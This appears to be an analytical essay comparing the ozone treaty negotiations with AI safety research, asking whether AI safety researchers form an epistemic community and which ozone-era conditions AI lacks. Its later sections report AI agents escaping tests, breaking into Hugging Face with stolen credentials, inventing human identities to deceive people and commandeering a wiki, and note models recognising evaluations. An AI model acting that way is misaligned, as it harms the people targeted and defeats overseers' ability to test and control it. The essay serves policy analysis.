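| | Expert influence | National interest | Industry pressure |
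|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted order | Experts describe the danger, officials change their view, and then they draft the position | Officials receive estimates of harm and cost, and then choose the terms that benefit the country most | Companies ask for equal rules abroad, and then officials adopt terms the companies can accept |
| Events that fit | The EPA's long-term projections of 1985 and workshops of 1986 came before the position | By November the EPA had estimated future deaths from skin cancer | The main industry association accepted international controls in September |
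| Events that fit badly | The White House science office had expert advice but opposed deep cuts in 1987 | The president's economists did not compare costs and benefits until May 1987 | American producers protested against even a 50 per cent cut |

The government may have sought a treaty and deep cuts for different reasons. The companies' wish for equal rules could help explain why it sought a treaty, but not why it proposed cuts that the companies opposed.

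Even clear evidence of industry pressure would not rule out the experts' influence. In 1975 DuPont promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop making chlorofluorocarbons if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Grundmann argues that this promise later constrained the company. The scientists may therefore have influenced the government through the companies.

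The lawsuit against the EPA complicates the test because it fits all three explanations. It forced officials to consider the danger, required them to weigh the need for rules and gave companies a reason to want a treaty. The suit also relied on the EPA's 1980 notice, which drew on older expert advice. Scholars might therefore credit lawyers if they start the history in 1984, but chemists if they start it in 1974. Dunlop recommends studying long periods because experts' ideas can influence policy well after the experts themselves are no longer involved.

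Officials' public statements about science would not help much, because a government that mainly wanted to protect its manufacturers would also have cited the danger to ozone. Several other kinds of evidence would discriminate better:

- **Dated drafts.** If officials were already proposing near-total cuts before September 1986, the industry association's change of position cannot have prompted them.
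- **The origin of the 95 per cent figure.** A draft that started from the cut needed to stop chlorine from accumulating would favour expert influence. One that started from the cost of substitutes would favour national interest or industry pressure.
- **Changes of mind.** Suppose a State Department official opposed controls before a scientific workshop and supported them afterwards, with no new information about costs or the law. That would be strong evidence of persuasion.
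- **Views before the court settlement.** If officials already wanted deep cuts before December 1985, the court's timetable cannot have been what first convinced them.

Among the explanations for the deep cuts, industry pressure is the hardest to reconcile with the known order of events. That order does not distinguish expert influence from national interest, because the EPA supplied both the ozone projections and the estimates of how many Americans would die.

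## Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

Haas identified the ozone community after governments had signed the treaty, but scholars can look for a community among AI safety researchers before they know the outcome. These researchers study how to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, for example through AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape human control. They work in universities, companies, non-profit institutes and governments. To meet Haas's definition, they would have to share values, causal beliefs, standards for what counts as knowledge and a policy aim.

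In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) concluded that AI experts fit the definition of an epistemic community. But Belfield meant a much larger group than safety researchers, including graduate students, campaigners and some technology workers. The group's best-known campaigns opposed autonomous weapons and Google's work for the US military. Belfield asserted that members shared causal beliefs and tests of validity, but did not examine either in detail. People can sign a letter against autonomous weapons and disagree about other questions in AI, so Belfield's conclusion does not settle the question for safety researchers.

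### An epistemic culture

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its members drew on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. They were also interested in existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

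According to the study's abstract, members sustain the community through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online debates about AI, decides to make a career of reducing its risks, and takes a job building language models. By then, the community has influenced her reading, her choice of work, and her idea of what makes a model safe.

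The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives examples from the field. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, researchers must earn the trust of existing members. Moderators suggest posting good work on LessWrong, a more open forum, and do not consider a professional job in the field sufficient. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism that also supports Transformer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI.

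"Epistemic culture" is a sociological term for the practices a field uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues accordingly define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas also required agreement about causes and a common policy enterprise. People can use the same forums and still argue about how dangerous AI is. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, Ahmed recalled meeting people wearing effective altruist merchandise who liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

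The choice of sites also makes a finding of cohesion more likely. Forums, career advice and prizes exist partly to bring people together, so studying them reveals less about safety researchers who never use them.

### Who works with whom

Co-authorship is a more systematic measure of which researchers form a community. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) examined the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

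Roytburg and Miller used keywords to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 people, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. To test whether the network's shape could explain this division, they shuffled the labels and rewired the links at random a thousand times. The real network was significantly more divided than the random ones.

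Other results suggest a weaker split. About 51 per cent of authors in the network were mixed, so many researchers had published work that touched on both fields. Roytburg and Miller stressed that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors.

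The study is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers form partly separate networks. It cannot show that safety researchers agree with one another, because two people can co-write a paper on testing models and still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. It also omits preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship among 1,815 researchers across 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. Chains of co-authors connected more than 95 per cent of the researchers. Fewer than 10 per cent had several affiliations, but they made up over 60 per cent of the most central quarter of the network. The large AI companies mostly worked with their own staff. The students therefore compared the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge,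 money and computing power but remain independent. They had picked the papers by hand from reading lists and prominent researchers' work, which probably made the network look more connected. Several readers objected that 200 papers were too few.

### Values

Almost all safety researchers want to prevent AI from causing harm, but so do many people outside the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk about their work. It would also count most AI ethics researchers as safety researchers. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that the two groups had the same goals and differed only in their methods, although one complained that "the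 safety groups have money and presence".

A narrower group prioritizes preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Roytburg and Miller trace this priority largely to effective altruism. Critics reply that this focus diverts money and attention from people AI systems are already harming. The two sides disagree about values as well as probabilities.

Even people who take the extinction risk seriously want different futures. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses effective altruism of being too willing to hand the future to AI and calls on humanists to take the lead. Safety tests cannot settle whether humans should always remain in charge. The field as a whole therefore shares only a general wish to prevent harm. Smaller groups within it share the stronger principled beliefs that Haas had in mind.

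### Causes and the size of the risk

The best evidence of agreement about causes is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as damage to labour markets, and explained how some of the harms could happen. For example, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

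Experts can accept that a catastrophe might happen and still disagree about how likely it is. In the International Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. The report thus gives officials a common list of dangers but no agreed estimate of their size.

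Contributing to the report also does not prove that someone shares the field's beliefs. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual writer. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. All three reject a premise behind many warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

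In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit the speed of AI's effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. A forecast based only on AI's ability to discover drugs would therefore predict cures too early. The same argument applies to some harms, if an AI system needs people or institutions to carry out its plans.

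Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would sweep such obstacles aside. They see alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, as only one of the defences society needs. They want resilience, the capacity to withstand failures and misuse, to become central. They have not dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, but say their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. By Haas's stricter test of shared variables and equations, they are outside the community that produces those forecasts.

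Other experts reject more of the field's premises. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as if it were a separate species. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies, because systems that predict protein shapes, play chess and generate text have little in common. Her objection is fair against sweeping claims about "AI", but weaker against the International Report, which covers only general-purpose systems that can perform many such tasks.

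In the interview with Hendrix, the social scientist Jenna Burrell refused to debate superintelligence on its supporters' terms. She preferred to build tools for specific problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because people could understand and control them more easily. Her proposal would avoid some of the risks that safety researchers study, but it offers little help with general-purpose systems that companies have already released.

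Safety researchers and many of their critics therefore agree on several ways AI could cause harm, but disagree about how fast the danger will grow, whether institutions would slow it down, and whether superintelligence is a useful way to think about it.

### Tests of what counts as knowledge

Researchers who disagree about the danger of AI could still form an epistemic community if they agreed on what evidence would change their minds. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers cannot simply borrow the standards of ordinary AI research. A 99.9 per cent success rate might be excellent for translation, but a safety researcher needs to know what happens in the other 0.1 per cent of cases and whether an attacker could make such failures more common. A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

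Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice.

| Practice | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |
| States the remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports its results completely | 1 |

Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, so the exact proportions are unreliable. Still, if independent verification were routine, at least one of the ten papers should have cited it. Alignment researchers are evidently willing to admit uncertainty, but they seldom have outsiders check their main claims. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles to remedy this, which suggests that the field has not yet settled its standards. Osborne and Barez, two Oxford researchers, raised a related complaint in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026),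 calling for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Many safety researchers also avoid peer review because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Forums give faster criticism, but much of it comes from people who already share the writer's assumptions. Some researchers have warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. Those scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour, and people who already fear rogue AI may do the same with a model's.

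Claims about extinction are even harder to test. Masley, a sympathetic writer, concedes in *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much* (2026) that nobody can test them by the scientific method today, and compares them to forecasts of a war with China. Governments plan for wars even though such forecasts can't be tested in a laboratory, so the lack of a test is no reason to ignore the warnings. But Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw its advice if evidence undermined its causal beliefs, and no present experiment could refute a prediction about systems that do not yet exist.

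Some of the dispute can be tested now. Kapoor and colleagues are asking AI agents to do open-ended research and experts to review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected the first batch, and the tests will continue with newer models. If agents began to pass, forecasters and sceptics would both have reason to treat the result as evidence about recursive self-improvement. But shared tests of validity are the weakest of Haas's four features in the field as a whole.

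### Research priorities and policy

Safety researchers find it easier to agree on what to study. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who came from AI companies, universities, civil society and governments. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove from downloaded models. It also made societal resilience a separate research area, four months before Kapoor and colleagues called it the most neglected defence.

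This agreement does not require a common estimate of the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 50 per cent can both want better tests. The Singapore Consensus observes that sharing a research agenda puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and others worked on both it and the International Report, so the two are not fully independent.

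The International Report makes no specific policy recommendations either. Both documents could inform laws, but neither commits its contributors to a common policy enterprise. Contributors can agree that developers need better ways to detect dangerous behaviour and still disagree about whether governments should delay a model until those methods exist.

People with opposing forecasts about AI agree on some policies. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and researchers who had described a rapid route to superintelligence all supported transparency from developers, independent audits and a ban on unmonitored recursive self-improvement. These measures make sense whether AI transforms society in three years or thirty. They form the beginnings of a shared policy aim, but its supporters do not all hold the same causal beliefs.

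The agreement does not extend to halting AI development. PauseAI and other campaigners want to stop the race to build more powerful systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide more time, but object to relying mainly on slower AI progress to protect society. Some safety researchers work for the developers that the campaigners want to stop.

### One community, several, or a movement

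AI safety could also be a social movement with expert members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes street protests and criticises a technical community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. In Haas's scheme, members of a movement share values and a policy aim but need not agree about causes. The campaign for a pause fits this description well, since a marcher who fears unemployment and a computer scientist who fears extinction can make the same demand. But the Singapore contributors agreed on technical research, not on a political demand, so the description fits them poorly.

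Safety and ethics researchers don't easily combine into one community either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and existing harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This overlap gives them reasons to cooperate, but Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires more than a few common problems.

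The best candidate for an epistemic community is the smaller network of people who prioritize preventing extinction or loss of control, believe that rapid progress makes such outcomes plausible, and want governments to restrain developers. The network has its own forums, training and funders, so its members' beliefs should be easier to document than those of the whole field. It lacks settled tests of evidence, so it only partly meets Haas's definition. Ethics researchers and the scholars associated with Kapoor and colleagues may form rival communities, with different accounts of what makes AI dangerous and how to reduce the danger.

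## Which conditions of the ozone case are missing for AI safety researchers?

The two cases are alike in other ways, but AI safety researchers lack two advantages that the ozone scientists had regardless of how closely they agreed. The ozone scientists could measure the problem without the manufacturers' permission, and the manufacturers had other products to sell.

### Few producers, and industry money

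AI development, like CFC production, is concentrated in a few companies, which makes rules easier to negotiate and enforce. Five firms made most of the world's CFCs, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. But the five CFC producers were all based in allied countries, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

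CFC producers and AI companies also funded research into the dangers of their own products, and some preferred common rules to acting alone. American CFC producers complained that the aerosol ban had favoured their European rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every leading developer should admit outside evaluators, so that others could verify any promise to slow down.

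DuPont publicly promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed them to be dangerous, and this promise may later have constrained the company. Anthropic once promised to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company has since abandoned such unilateral commitments. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Such promises are easier to enforce when outsiders can judge whether their conditions have been met. Scientists outside DuPont could do that for CFCs because they had their own evidence.

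### Employers and evidence

Most of the researchers on Haas's list worked for universities, research institutes or NASA, so no chemical company could fire them. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose models they study. Their employers give them access to unreleased systems and decide what they may tell others about those systems.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

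The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

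OpenAI has not specified what the three did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even on the company's account, its confidentiality rules determined which evidence about a public danger could be shared outside the company. Ozone scientists sometimes lost funding, as the British Antarctic researchers did in 1985, but they kept their instruments and could look for another sponsor. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its unreleased models and its records of how those models behaved.

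Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

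Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

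METR's access improved in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team and no longer had a veto over what they published, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). The company could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) could therefore report that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but other experts could not check most of the reasons for that estimate.

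A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

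Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The point about access is sound. The effect of the ties is harder to assess, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's methods.

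The ozone case suggests that control of the data matters more than social or financial ties. CFC manufacturers helped sponsor the 1987 Antarctic expedition, but they could not remove the readings that linked their product to ozone loss.

### Measuring the harm

Any government with a suitable instrument could measure the ozone overhead. Joseph Farman's team found the Antarctic loss in its own readings. The manufacturers controlled some production figures, but they did not control the evidence of harm.

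AI differs from the ozone case in who holds the evidence, as Anthropic's search for break-ins by its Claude models shows. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases. While gathering material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of outside review helped expose the error, but only Anthropic had the records needed to find it.

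Unlike past break-ins, which can be counted, the danger of losing control of AI has no agreed measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of that danger nascent at best. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check.

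Nuclear arms control had a better basis for verification than AI has. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers are trying to read an AI model's inner workings in a similar way, but experts do not yet accept any method as conclusive.

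### Cause, remedy and substitutes

Once scientists had traced ozone loss to chlorine, negotiators could add up the contributions of different chemicals and calculate how far emissions had to fall. AI risk has no comparable quantity. A cyberattack, a biological weapon and a model that escapes its developers' control have different causes, and two models trained with the same amount of computing power may not be equally dangerous.

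Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, attribute the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. They advise governments to keep their AI summits focused on the most advanced systems. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had that focus, but the Paris summit of 2025 added subjects such as the future of work and culture. Governments could make talks easier by returning to a narrower agenda, but they would still lack a single cause of harm to regulate.

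The availability of substitutes is an even bigger difference. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, so other gases could replace CFCs, but buyers of advanced AI want its capabilities, and some of those capabilities are themselves dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank or a thief. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so their abatement cost is far higher. Anthropic has also argued that "you can't do safety from second place", a comment that Mowshowitz lists among Calvin's complaints. A company that believes this will see falling behind as a danger in itself.

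Halons are a more hopeful comparison, because industrialised countries stopped producing them mostly by ending wasteful discharges. Better handling may also reduce some AI risks. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened because a test that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. A developer loses much less by isolating tests properly than by giving up a model, but isolation does not change how the model behaves when it does get a connection.

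### The incidents of 2026 as a shock

Haas expected that in a crisis officials would realize how little they understood and turn to experts for advice. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) lists two other major incidents by early September. In a British government test, agents invented human identities to deceive people. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board.

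In response to these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. According to Cotra, the incidents and the speed of recent progress convinced several researchers and company leaders that AI development should slow down soon. By contrast, in May 2024 Frazier judged in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that an earlier, well-publicised letter calling for a moratorium had done nothing to slow AI's momentum.

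The American government's response was weaker. The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Safety researchers had been asking for independent audits, so they may have influenced the accord. It also suited companies that wanted to avoid stricter rules, and the text alone cannot show whether the researchers' requests or the companies' interests mattered more.

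As with the ozone hole, people agreed that the incidents had happened before they agreed on why. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, and its September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

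An expedition settled the cause of the ozone hole within a year of the Montreal meeting. The closest equivalent for AI is METR's report on Hugging Face, which METR could write only because OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI also seems to have known about the wiki for many months before the public did. Anyone could measure the ozone hole when it returned each spring, but a company can decide whether and when the public learns of an AI incident. The incidents have therefore been a shock mainly to the companies and researchers closest to them so far.

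### Rivalry between states

No government gained a military advantage from refrigerants. Many officials expect AI to determine which country is the most powerful, and this changes what they think their country would lose through restraint. In the thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) examines why AI safety experts had no lasting influence on policy in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish concludes that the experts had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition constrained them. In the United States, the Biden administration's early interest in safety rules gave way to political division and pressure to deregulate. The Chinese government involved experts in its institutions and endorsed ethical principles for AI, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

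In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) was more optimistic about experts, arguing from the nuclear case that organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. Maas drew on Emanuel Adler's study in the 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, which credits American scientists and strategists with developing the ideas behind nuclear arms control agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union reached those agreements despite being bitter rivals, so rivalry alone cannot explain why AI experts have had less success.

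Other differences between nuclear weapons and AI may explain more. Fujimoto and Benz cite three from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI; AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure; and it advances faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear experts mainly had to persuade governments, which owned the weapons and could check one another's missiles. AI experts also have to persuade companies, and they cannot yet offer either government a reliable way to catch the other cheating.

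Recent American policy mostly supports Kalish's view. Even after the break-ins of 2026, the White House settled for voluntary promises in September's accord. Some states, however, have passed binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

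Chinese policy only partly fits Kalish's account. China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) require providers to uphold socialist values, which matches the emphasis on ideology in Kalish's account. But that year China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese leaders may have taken this concern from experts, though the declaration did not commit them to specific limits.

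American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These talks give some support to Maas, who nevertheless doubted that promises of human control would be enough, because complex systems have accidents even with people in charge.

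A shared fear of accidents could change how the United States and China see their interests. The United States would benefit from stopping American AI agents from breaking into American companies even if China did nothing, just as it stood to gain from cutting CFCs alone. Rivalry is therefore a weak reason to delay rules against that kind of harm. It is a stronger reason to delay rules that would slow the development of the most capable models, because a rival that ignored them could pull ahead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues similarly argue that the security risks of cooperation depend on the area of research (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

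### Which differences could change

| Condition missing for AI | Could it change? | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers whom producers cannot dismiss | Yes, quickly | Public funding and legal protection for people who report dangers |
| Evidence that producers do not control | Yes, quickly | A legal right for evaluators to see records and publish findings |
| An independent measure of harm | Perhaps | Tests that work even when a model recognises them |
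| States that do not expect restraint to cost them power | Perhaps | Reliable verification, or an accident that frightens both governments |
| A single cause | Probably not | Governments can only divide the problem into smaller ones |
| A harmless substitute | Not for capabilities that are themselves dangerous | Safeguards can reduce misuse but do not replace the capability |

Governments could change the first two conditions without any scientific advance. Banks already have to accept supervisors who work alongside their staff, and Amodei cited this arrangement as a precedent for admitting evaluators. But bank supervisors answer to a government and a bank cannot send them away, while METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.
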